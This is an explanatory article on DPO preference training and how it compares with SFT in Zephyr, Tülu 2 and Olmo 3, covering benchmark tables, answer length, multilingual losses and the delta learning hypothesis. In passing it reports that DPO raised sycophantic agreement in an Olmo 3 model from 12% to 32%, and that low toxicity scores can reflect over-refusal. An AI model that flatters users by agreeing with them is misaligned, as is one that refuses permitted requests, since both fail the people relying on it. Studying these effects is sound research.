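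The control isn't perfect either. Tunstall and colleagues list a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update) of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a fortyfold difference. If the extra SFT used the normal SFT rate, it may have disturbed the model more than a lower rate would have. The top-rated answers also weren't always good. With four models drawn evenly from 17 for each prompt, about 57% of prompts would have no answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo, so the top-rated answer could be worse than the UltraChat answers the model had already learned from.

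DPO seems to depend less on the quality of the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) splits UltraFeedback into subsets of 10,000 prompts, each with answers from only the strongest, middling or weakest models in the pool. Models trained on the three subsets performed about equally well overall. If the second stage worked mainly by imitation, the weakest answers should have produced a weaker model. These results suggest that GPT-4's choice between two answers matters more than which models wrote them.

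### Why DPO failed without SFT

The model trained only with DPO did terribly on both benchmarks because it hadn't learned to use the chat template, not because it lacked knowledge. The template is a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. One MT-Bench question asks what position you're in after overtaking the second person in a race. The DPO-only model correctly answered second place, in the same words as the model trained with SFT and DPO, but then kept printing empty system, user and assistant turns.

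Tunstall and colleagues report this failure without explaining it. One likely reason is that the chosen and rejected answers follow the same template. DPO learns from differences between the two answers, so it learns little about what they share. SFT raises the probability of every token in the example, including the marker that ends the answer.

In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), Saeidi, Verma and colleagues reran the experiment with Zephyr's base model, SFT model and preference data. Their DPO-only model also scored below the SFT model on MT-Bench, but it scored higher on MMLU, 63.1 to 60.9. It had kept its exam knowledge but lacked the ability to hold a conversation.

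Other preference methods depend less on SFT. *KTO* (2024) introduces a method of the same name that trains on answers labeled individually as good or bad, rather than on comparisons between two answers. In its tests on Llama models, DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models tended to "ramble and hallucinate entire conversations." KTO kept answers at about their original length, and at 13 and 30 billion parameters it did about as well without SFT as with it. Saeidi and colleagues found that KTO and another method, CPO, came close to the SFT model on MT-Bench without a separate SFT stage. But CPO's loss also trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, as SFT does, so it doesn't really skip SFT.

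A small amount of SFT may be enough to prepare a model for DPO. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference data. They found that DPO works poorly on a base model that has had no SFT, which they call the cold start problem. On grade-school math, the base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to reason step by step. They checked 50 answers by hand and found that after DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model did some reasoning but hadn't learned the required format. When they used 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT first, the model learned the format and its math scores improved substantially.

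With a lower β, and so a weaker KL penalty, DPO alone got slightly better at math. This fits their explanation that the base model is a poor reference when the desired answers are very different from its own. Once the model had some SFT, more preference data usually helped. On summarization, helpfulness and grade-school math, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, though, SFT alone was best.

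### Three epochs of DPO

The released Zephyr model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, 0.70 above the SFT model, and won 90.6% (±1.0) of AlpacaEval comparisons, about 5 percentage points more than the SFT model. The AlpacaEval gain is about three times its standard error. But the team didn't train a control with three epochs of extra SFT. They also used MT-Bench to compare different numbers of epochs, so the 7.34 is probably slightly inflated.

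After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which Tunstall and colleagues took as a sign of strong overfitting. To their surprise, extra epochs did not lower its scores on either chat benchmark. InstructGPT's SFT models had also improved in people's ratings after they began to overfit. In DPO's case, part of the reason may be that pairs the model already ranks by a large margin barely affect further updates.

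When the Zephyr team ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. They don't explain why, but this means the measured benefit of DPO depends on which SFT checkpoint it starts from. The right amount of DPO is unclear even for Zephyr, since Saeidi and colleagues got their best MT-Bench scores with only 1,000 to 10,000 preference pairs from Zephyr's own data.

### Better chat scores, little change in ability

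Tunstall and colleagues illustrate the effect of DPO with an MT-Bench question about a startup's total investment in software over two years, with $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model answered $16,000. The DPO model worked through both years and gave the correct answer, $12,000. For a follow-up question about the third year, in which the investment halves again, the SFT model answered $8,000, while the DPO model correctly answered $2,000. However, the DPO model also gave the three-year total as $12,000, although the amounts it had just listed add up to $14,000.

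Tunstall and colleagues label this example cherry-picked, and broader tests suggest that it isn't typical. They claim that DPO improves academic performance, but they compare Zephyr with other companies' models, not with their own SFT checkpoint. *KTO* provides the missing comparison by training Zephyr's SFT model with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard, in the last row, is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

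| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 |

A one-point gain on GSM8K is a small improvement in math ability. The MMLU gain may not be real, because Saeidi and colleagues measured a one-point loss after DPO, from 60.9 to 59.9. However, the choice of algorithm could be limiting the scores. In the same experiment, KTO raised GSM8K to 53.5 using the same data, though this result comes from the paper that introduced KTO and would be more convincing if others replicated it.

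PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts similarly improved chat more than ability. Cui and colleagues applied it to UltraLM-13B, a chat model already trained with SFT, using a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and several other preference datasets. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 80.7% to 86.3%, while the average over question-answering and multiple-choice benchmarks rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

The chat gains have a circularity problem like InstructGPT's, because GPT-4 both chose the better answers for training and judged the results. Cui and colleagues checked their PPO model with human judges, who gave it an average win rate of 64.3%, compared with 67.3% from GPT-4. The two differed more on individual sets of prompts. On prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to GPT-3.5-turbo in 61% of comparisons, while the human judges preferred it in 46%. On another set, the humans rated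 it higher than GPT-4 did. Tunstall and colleagues report no human evaluation of Zephyr.

### A small model where DPO added little

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and the two combined on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

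| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Adding DPO to the best SFT checkpoint raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of the 40,430 evaluation examples. Feng and Yang ran each setup only once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The amount of data had a far larger effect in a separate SFT experiment, where going from 2,830 training examples to 283,000 raised accuracy from 78.7% to 88.7%.

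DPO worked without SFT here because the preference pairs contained the same information as the labels. The model gives each of the two labels a raw score, $z_w$ for the correct one and $z_l$ for the wrong one, and converts these scores into probabilities. With only two options, the SFT loss and the DPO loss that Feng and Yang give, which leaves out the reference model, become almost identical:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z_w-z_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w-z_l)\big)$$

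The only difference is the factor β, set to 0.2. Both losses push the correct label's score above the wrong one's, so they should give similar results. Zephyr's comparisons are different because a rejected answer can show the model a specific mistake that the good answer doesn't.

Feng and Yang's second task was closer to ordinary text generation. GPT-2 had to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. They scored its continuations on a 100-point scale by character overlap with the original. DPO on two sets of pairs improved the score by 0.19 and 0.28 points over SFT, about the size of the variation between random seeds. With the largest set, 325 pairs from 65 prompts, no epoch of DPO improved on the SFT model. These datasets are tiny, so the results don't rule out a larger benefit for small models with more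 data.

*KTO* also found that adding a preference stage after SFT gave almost no benefit in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the older Pythia and Llama families and a much larger mix of human preference data. Zephyr also has 7 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain its MT-Bench gain. *KTO* suggests that stronger base models, and models whose SFT data is less similar to the preference data, would gain more from the preference stage. Both conditions apply to Zephyr, which started from the stronger Mistral 7B and was fine-tuned on UltraChat before preference training on UltraFeedback. In the *KTO* experiments, the SFT examples were chosen answers from the preference data, so the models had already learned to imitate some of the better answers before the preference stage.

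## Tülu 2: the same DPO recipe at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters

Zephyr was a single 7-billion-parameter model, so it couldn't show whether DPO affects larger models the same way. Later in 2023, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington applied Zephyr's DPO settings to Tülu 2, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 2. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores before and after DPO at three sizes. Chat scores mostly rose, but scores on questions in languages other than English dropped sharply in the two larger models.

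### One recipe for three models

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for two epochs on the same 326,154 examples. About a third came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots and then shared. Just under a third came from FLAN, and half of those included step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's models wrote much of the rest. The team also wrote 140 examples so that the models would answer correctly when asked about their name and developers.

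For the second stage, the Tülu 2 team ran three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs, or roughly 6,000 updates of 32 pairs each. They used the same β, learning rate and batch size as Tunstall and colleagues, and were surprised that these settings worked at every model size. The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days and produced what the team believed was the largest publicly released DPO model at the time.

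At each size, the two checkpoints differ only by the DPO stage, so comparing them shows the effect of that stage. However, the team trained no control with extra SFT on the chosen answers and reports one run per size. It halved the SFT learning rate for the largest model but kept the DPO rate the same, so differences between sizes could come partly from using settings chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model.

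### Scores before and after DPO

Each cell gives the score after SFT, the score after DPO and the change.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 (% wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 (+11.2) | 78.9 → 89.5 (+10.6) | 86.6 → 95.1 (+8.5) |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 (+0.3) | 55.4 → 55.3 (−0.1) | 67.3 → 67.8 (+0.5) |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 (+0.5) | 46.0 → 49.5 (+3.5) | 73.0 → 71.5 (−1.5) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) | 48.5 → 45.5 (−3.0) | 49.5 → 49.4 (−0.1) | 68.4 → 66.0 (−2.4) |
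| HumanEval, ten attempts | 36.9 → 40.0 (+3.1) | 49.0 → 48.9 (−0.1) | 68.5 → 68.9 (+0.4) |
| TydiQA (F1) | 46.4 → 44.5 (−1.9) | 53.2 → 39.7 (−13.5) | 53.6 → 35.8 (−17.8) |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 (−6.5) | 1.7 → 1.1 (−0.6) | 0.5 → 0.2 (−0.3) |
| Reported average | 54.7 → 56.3 (+1.6) | 61.5 → 61.6 (+0.1) | 73.8 → 72.1 (−1.7) |

The average counts ToxiGen as 100 minus the percentage of toxic outputs. The printed 7B average after DPO seems to be wrong, because the seven scores average 57.1, which would make the gain 2.4 points.

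Ivison and colleagues write that DPO improved AlpacaEval scores by 13% on average. This is a relative increase, and the average gain across the three sizes is about 10 percentage points. For example, a rise from 73.9 to 85.1 is a gain of 11.2 points, or 15%.

The 70B model had less room to improve, so its smaller gain doesn't mean that DPO did less for it. DPO cut the share of comparisons that the 7B model failed to win by 43%, from 26.1% to 14.9%, and cut the 70B model's share by 63%, from 13.4% to 4.9%. Scores this high are also a poor guide to overall quality. The 70B model scored 95.1%, above the 91.2% for GPT-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that did the judging, but on MT-Bench the same judge gave the 70B model an average of only 7.89 and GPT-4-0613 an average of 9.18.

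Replacing the SFT mixture used for the first Tülu models with the new one raised AlpacaEval scores by 9.4 points at 7B, 11.2 at 13B and 3.8 at 70B, without any preference training. DPO added further gains on this benchmark, which were about as large as those from the new data at 7B and 13B and more than twice as large at 70B.

MT-Bench gives a less favorable picture of DPO:

| Size | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, SFT then DPO | Answer length, SFT | Answer length, SFT then DPO |
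|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 1,248 | 1,437 |
| 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 1,034 | 1,414 |
| 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 1,011 | 1,414 |

The lengths are averages over AlpacaEval answers, in characters. The 7B model didn't improve on MT-Bench, although its AlpacaEval win rate rose by more than 11 points. Zephyr gained 0.70 on MT-Bench but only about 5 points on AlpacaEval. The two models had different base models and SFT data, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One possible explanation comes from *KTO*, which suggests that models gain less when their SFT data resembles the preference data. Tülu 2's SFT mixture and UltraFeedback both draw on ShareGPT, FLAN and Evol-Instruct, a set of machine-written instructions.

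After DPO, answers were 15% longer at 7B, 37% longer at 13B and 40% longer at 70B. They were still much shorter than Zephyr's, which averaged 2,721 characters. Longer answers may have raised the GPT-4 judge's scores, but the 7B model had the largest AlpacaEval gain and the smallest increase in length, so length can't fully explain the gains.

ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier to detect toxic replies. SFT cut the 7B base model's rate of toxic replies from 77.3% to 7.0%, and DPO then cut it to 0.5%. A model can also score low by refusing too readily. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, suspected this of the first Tülu models, and Ivison and colleagues left DPO's effect on refusals in Tülu 2 to future work.

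### The multilingual loss

In the TydiQA test, the model sees a passage and a question in the same language and has to give a short answer from the passage. Adding the base models' scores shows how much each stage contributed to the loss:

| Size | Base model | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.2 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| 13B | 56.5 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| 70B | 62.6 | 53.6 | 35.8 |

The 70B model scored highest of the three before fine-tuning and lowest after both stages. Its score fell 9.0 points with SFT and another 17.8 with DPO.

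Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that is mostly English. Neither dataset deliberately includes other languages, so DPO may move the model further from the kind of text TydiQA requires. They suggest adding multilingual data to both stages.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The SFT data was less English than the team intended. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran language-detection software on it and found that about 13.1% was in other languages, mostly from ShareGPT. They didn't analyze UltraFeedback, so the preference data could still be the problem. But all three models trained on the same preference pairs, and the performance drop from DPO was nine times as large at 70B as at 7B. A shortage of other languages doesn't by itself explain why the larger model lost more.

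Another possible cause is the scoring method. Because F1 depends on word overlap, it penalizes extra words even when the answer is right. One TydiQA question asks when classical mechanics originated, and the reference answer is "17th century". Suppose a model replies "Classical mechanics originated in the 17th century". Leaving out "the", two of its six words match. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is

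$$\frac{2\times\frac13\times 1}{\frac13+1}=0.5$$

The model gets half credit for a correct answer. DPO might therefore lower TydiQA scores by making answers longer, without reducing the models' language ability. The 7B model's answers grew least and its TydiQA score fell least, which fits this explanation. But this comparison covers only three models, and the lengths come from AlpacaEval rather than TydiQA.

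Experiments with SFT alone also point to answer style. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on several datasets and tested each model on TydiQA. The base model scored 43.2. It scored 31.1 after training on Alpaca, whose answers average 65 tokens, and 23.5 after training on a version with GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, which average 162 tokens. On the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, training on ShareGPT alone reduced the score from 56.8 to 31.6, a larger drop than DPO caused in any Tülu 2 model. Yet ShareGPT also supplied most of the non-English text in Tülu 2's mixture.

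Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, because many of the datasets contain little or no multilingual text. That explanation doesn't fit ShareGPT well, or Open Assistant, which consists of human-written conversations in many languages. Training on Open Assistant cut the 13B model's score to 33.4. Answer length doesn't explain every case either. Dolly's answers average 91 tokens, longer than Alpaca's, yet training on Dolly raised the score to 46.5.

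Ryan and colleagues retested the 7B models with a more lenient scorer, designed to agree with experts about whether two answers are equivalent. By this measure, Tülu improved on its base model in six of nine languages, although the strict F1 score had shown a loss. They credit the multilingual SFT data for the improvement. Zephyr, whose SFT dialogues were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of nine languages even with lenient scoring, which supports this explanation. Ryan and colleagues didn't test the 13B and 70B models, where DPO did the most damage.

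Since the team released all the checkpoints, several checks would need no new training:

- Score English separately. TydiQA includes English questions, so a similar drop there would rule out a shortage of multilingual data as the main cause.
- Rescore the 13B and 70B answers leniently. If the loss mostly disappears, the models still find the right answers but add too many words.
- Check the language of the answers. A model that understands a Finnish passage but replies in English would score badly on word overlap.

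Repeating DPO at 13B or 70B with some of the English pairs replaced by pairs in other languages would directly test Ivison and colleagues' explanation. A third run with short English answers would separate the effect of language from the effect of answer length.

### Why the comparison leaves out TruthfulQA

Ivison and colleagues normally test their models on TruthfulQA, but they skip it for models trained on UltraFeedback because that dataset contains the benchmark's prompts. Such overlap between training and test data is called contamination.

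Cui and colleagues deliberately included every TruthfulQA question, and GPT-4 could use the benchmark's reference answers when it rated the replies. DPO on the resulting preference pairs therefore trains a model to prefer better answers to the test questions. Cui and colleagues checked their data for overlap with AlpacaEval but not with TruthfulQA, and advised users to remove contaminated examples.

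Zephyr was trained on the same data. Tunstall and colleagues reported that it scored 57.44 on TruthfulQA, the highest of the 7B models they compared, and used this as part of their evidence that DPO improves academic performance. That score doesn't show how much the contamination helped. Zephyr couldn't simply have memorized which option to pick, because their test was multiple-choice and UltraFeedback contains free-form answers.

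*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the overlap alongside several similar cases, all found by searching for matching eight-token sequences. *SmolTulu* (2024) measured 0.61% contamination with TruthfulQA in the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

The omission leaves a gap in the evidence, because InstructGPT's automatic scores showed a large gain in truthfulness from PPO. For Tülu 2, only the effect of SFT is known. SFT raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 31.1% to 55.8% at 13B and from 38.2% to 62.2% at 70B.

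### Did DPO change the models' abilities?

Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO "does not significantly change model capabilities", except for multilingual ability. In their opening summary, they leave out this exception and write that DPO improves open-ended answers without degrading capabilities. They report no significance tests for either claim.

MMLU supports them best because it covers many subjects and no model's score moved by more than half a point. GSM8K is less informative because the evaluation uses only 200 of its 1,319 test problems. Each problem is worth half a point, so the 13B model's 3.5-point gain is seven problems and the 70B model's loss is three. The standard error is about 3 points per score, which is too large to detect a modest improvement or decline. HumanEval has 164 problems and is similarly imprecise.

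BBH scores fell at all three sizes, though by only 0.1 at 13B, and Zephyr's SFT model also scored lower on BBH after DPO. The drops may reflect a small loss of reasoning ability or a change in format. The scoring program looks for the words "So the answer is" and takes the next word as the answer. If the phrase is missing, it compares the whole response with the correct answer, so a model that reasons correctly but words its conclusion differently gets no credit.

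MT-Bench's categories show a similar split between conversation and problem solving. After DPO, roleplay scores rose by 0.32 points at 7B, 1.10 at 13B and 0.95 at 70B. At the same sizes, math scores fell by 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05, and coding scores fell by 0.08, 0.70 and 0.40. Each category has only 20 graded replies, so no single change means much, but neither math nor coding improved at any size. However, the 70B model's reasoning score rose from 5.50 to 7.00.

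The overall average hides much of this because it includes AlpacaEval and ToxiGen. On the other five benchmarks, the average change was −0.2 points at 7B, −2.1 at 13B and −4.2 at 70B. TydiQA accounts for most of the decline, and without it the average change is less than one point at every size. The team's claim is therefore reasonable for English knowledge, and there was no clear effect on math or code in these tests. The larger models' drop on TydiQA could reflect lost ability in other languages, wordier answers, or both.

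## Olmo 3: preference pairs built from a strong and a weak model

Preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's rely on strong models to write and judge the answers. Using strong models makes sense if a model learns mainly by moving toward the chosen answer, but Zephyr's imitation control had already cast doubt on that idea. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further and asked whether a model can improve from pairs in which even the chosen answer is worse than what it already writes.

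Imitating such an answer should harm the model, or at best do nothing. According to the delta learning hypothesis, the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta) can still indicate which changes are improvements, and preference optimization can use it to train the model to write better answers than either one. The hypothesis claims only that this works for some pairs of a better and a worse answer.

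### Training on answers worse than the model's own

For a first test, the team kept only the UltraFeedback answers by models rated clearly below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models. They then trained two Llama 3 chat models on what remained. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
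|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The damage from imitation is much larger than the gain from DPO, which is only 0.6 points for the 8B model.

A toy experiment, in which an answer's "quality" is its number of bold section headings, shows the effect more clearly. Before training, the 3B model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

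| Training data | Headings per answer after training |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned to write more headings, even though the answers in the training pairs had fewer than its own. The pairs favored three headings over two, but none included an answer that was rejected for having too many. The model kept adding headings until nearly every word was one.

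A third experiment used the 8B model's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones, so the training data contained no answers better than the 8B model's own. DPO raised the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain could be noise, but reversing the pairs lowered the score to 63.2, as the hypothesis predicts.

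### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint. They kept Tülu 3's 271,000 preference prompts but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen answer, the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected answer, and no judge checked which was better. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
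|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of the lower-cost datasets matched the original Tülu 3 dataset, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen answers lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computation. Tülu 3's dataset had also relied on GPT-4o to judge the answers, and skipping that step saved about $10,000. Model size was a good substitute for the judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ordering on 80.5% of pairs, and training on those labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on the older OLMo 2 7B, which scored 55.0 with it and 54.8 with its own preference data.

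Calling Qwen 2.5 3B "weak" needs some qualification. Its average score is about the same as the Tülu checkpoint's, but it is far better at competition math, scoring 63.1 on MATH against Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come partly from moving toward better answers. The evidence is clearer on benchmarks where the model that wrote the chosen responses was no better than Tülu. Qwen scored 64.0 on IFEval, and training on its pairs raised Tülu from 71.3 to 78.6. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, and training on its pairs raised Tülu from 76.0 to 81.5.

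To find out how large the delta has to be, the team paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. Under DPO, Tülu's benchmark average rose with the gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two models until the gap reached about 0.55 points, and then leveled off. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. However, Tülu's SFT data already included human-written and GPT-4o answers, which may have left less to gain from more SFT.

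Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both answers fell, as in the cases that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does more harm when both answers are much better than those of the model being trained, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

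### Why contrast can help where imitation doesn't

The mathematics of DPO offers one explanation. Suppose a strong model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and a weak model $R$ writes all the rejected ones. The reward that best explains the labels is then the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution of the penalized objective gives

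$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The strong and weak models' probabilities affect the optimum only through their ratio. Suppose the model in training checks its arithmetic in 50% of answers, the strong model in 40% and the weak model in 10%. Imitating the strong model would pull the rate down from 50% toward 40%. But the strong-to-weak ratio is 4 for answers with a check and 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, for answers without one. With β = 1, the optimum therefore raises the odds of a check from 1:1 to 6:1, which is 86% of answers. With β = 0.1, the optimum would be to check practically every time. Real training stops long before the optimum, but the exponent 1/β helps to explain the runaway headings.

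Errors that both models make equally often have a ratio of 1, so they cancel out, whereas SFT on the strong model's answers would teach them. But the ratio includes every difference between the two models, not just quality. For example, Blank and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3's 7B instruct model rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a normal distribution. An ideal parameter vector $\theta^*$ defines a boundary, and the input's true label depends on which side it falls. The smaller the angle between a model's parameters and $\theta^*$, the more accurate the model.

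Two teacher models label each input, and the student trains to prefer the label $y_c$ from the more accurate teacher to the label $y_r$ from the other. For one input, the update points in the direction $(y_c-y_r)\,x$, so it is zero when the teachers agree. When they disagree, one of them is right, and more often than not it's the more accurate one. The average update over all inputs points in the direction $u_c-u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the two teachers' parameter vectors scaled to length 1.

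The vector $u_c-u_r$ always has a component pointing toward $\theta^*$, however poor the teachers are. The rest is noise from the teachers' errors, which harms the student if it aligns with the student's errors. This rarely happens in high dimensions, because randomly drawn error directions are almost perpendicular. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

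The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be small. If the errors in that example are exactly perpendicular, the geometry implies that the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and would fall toward 57% with further training, so training has to stop early. The assumption about random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from overlapping web text and probably share many mistakes. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model.

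### How the Olmo 3 team built its pairs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used delta learning in Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Like Tülu 3, Olmo 3 comes with its training data and the checkpoints from each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes a long reasoning trace before its answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Ai2 trained both with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

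For Think, the team collected 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with reasoning traces. A method like UltraFeedback's needs answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models showed their reasoning at the time. The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but did not filter the rejected ones because a mistake could provide a useful contrast.

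The Instruct dataset has about 260,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues break it down into 125,000 delta learning pairs from the same two Qwen models with reasoning switched off, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations whose chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply.

The GPT-judged pairs brought no improvement at first, even though the team had updated the OLMo 2 recipe with a better judge and better models. The next table shows the average score over nine benchmarks after DPO on a 7B development checkpoint.

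| Preference data | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| GPT-judged, with newer judge and models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ettinger and colleagues think the newer models were all so good that the two answers in a pair barely differed. Making the rejected answers worse fixed this, whereas Zephyr's team had picked them at random. Combining the two sources gave the best average score, but most of its lead over delta learning alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

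Adding more pairs didn't always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a math contest kept rising after that. Extra coding prompts lowered coding scores. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

### Further SFT on the same chosen answers

Ettinger and colleagues also ran the control that most developers leave out. They trained one copy of a 7B Think checkpoint with DPO and another copy with more SFT on the chosen answers. AIME is a difficult American high-school math contest, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the average covers ten benchmarks.

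| Model | Average | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 71.0 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers | 83.2 | 80.3 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |

The extra SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO improved math and code but slightly reduced MMLU, and the DPO model scored even lower on IFEval than the model with extra SFT. Training on the contrast between responses was therefore clearly better overall, but not on every skill.

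It's odd that imitating Qwen3 32B did so much damage, because it beats the Olmo checkpoint on all ten benchmarks. When SFT made a model worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments, the chosen answers were no better than what the model already wrote, and their Tülu checkpoint improved when it imitated stronger models. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 32B's answers were still worse than the examples the Olmo checkpoint had already learned from. That's plausible, because the SFT traces came largely from two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the team had tested many of the code and instruction-following examples for correctness. But slightly worse answers from a good model shouldn't lower the score on a math contest by ten points. A learning rate that was too high for a finished checkpoint could also have contributed, as it could have in Zephyr's control.

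### Scores before and after DPO

The table gives scores for the released models after SFT and then after DPO. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Higher safety scores are better.

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
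| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.1 → 83.7 | 88.8 → 89.1 | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 → 60.6 | 70.5 → 74.5 | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
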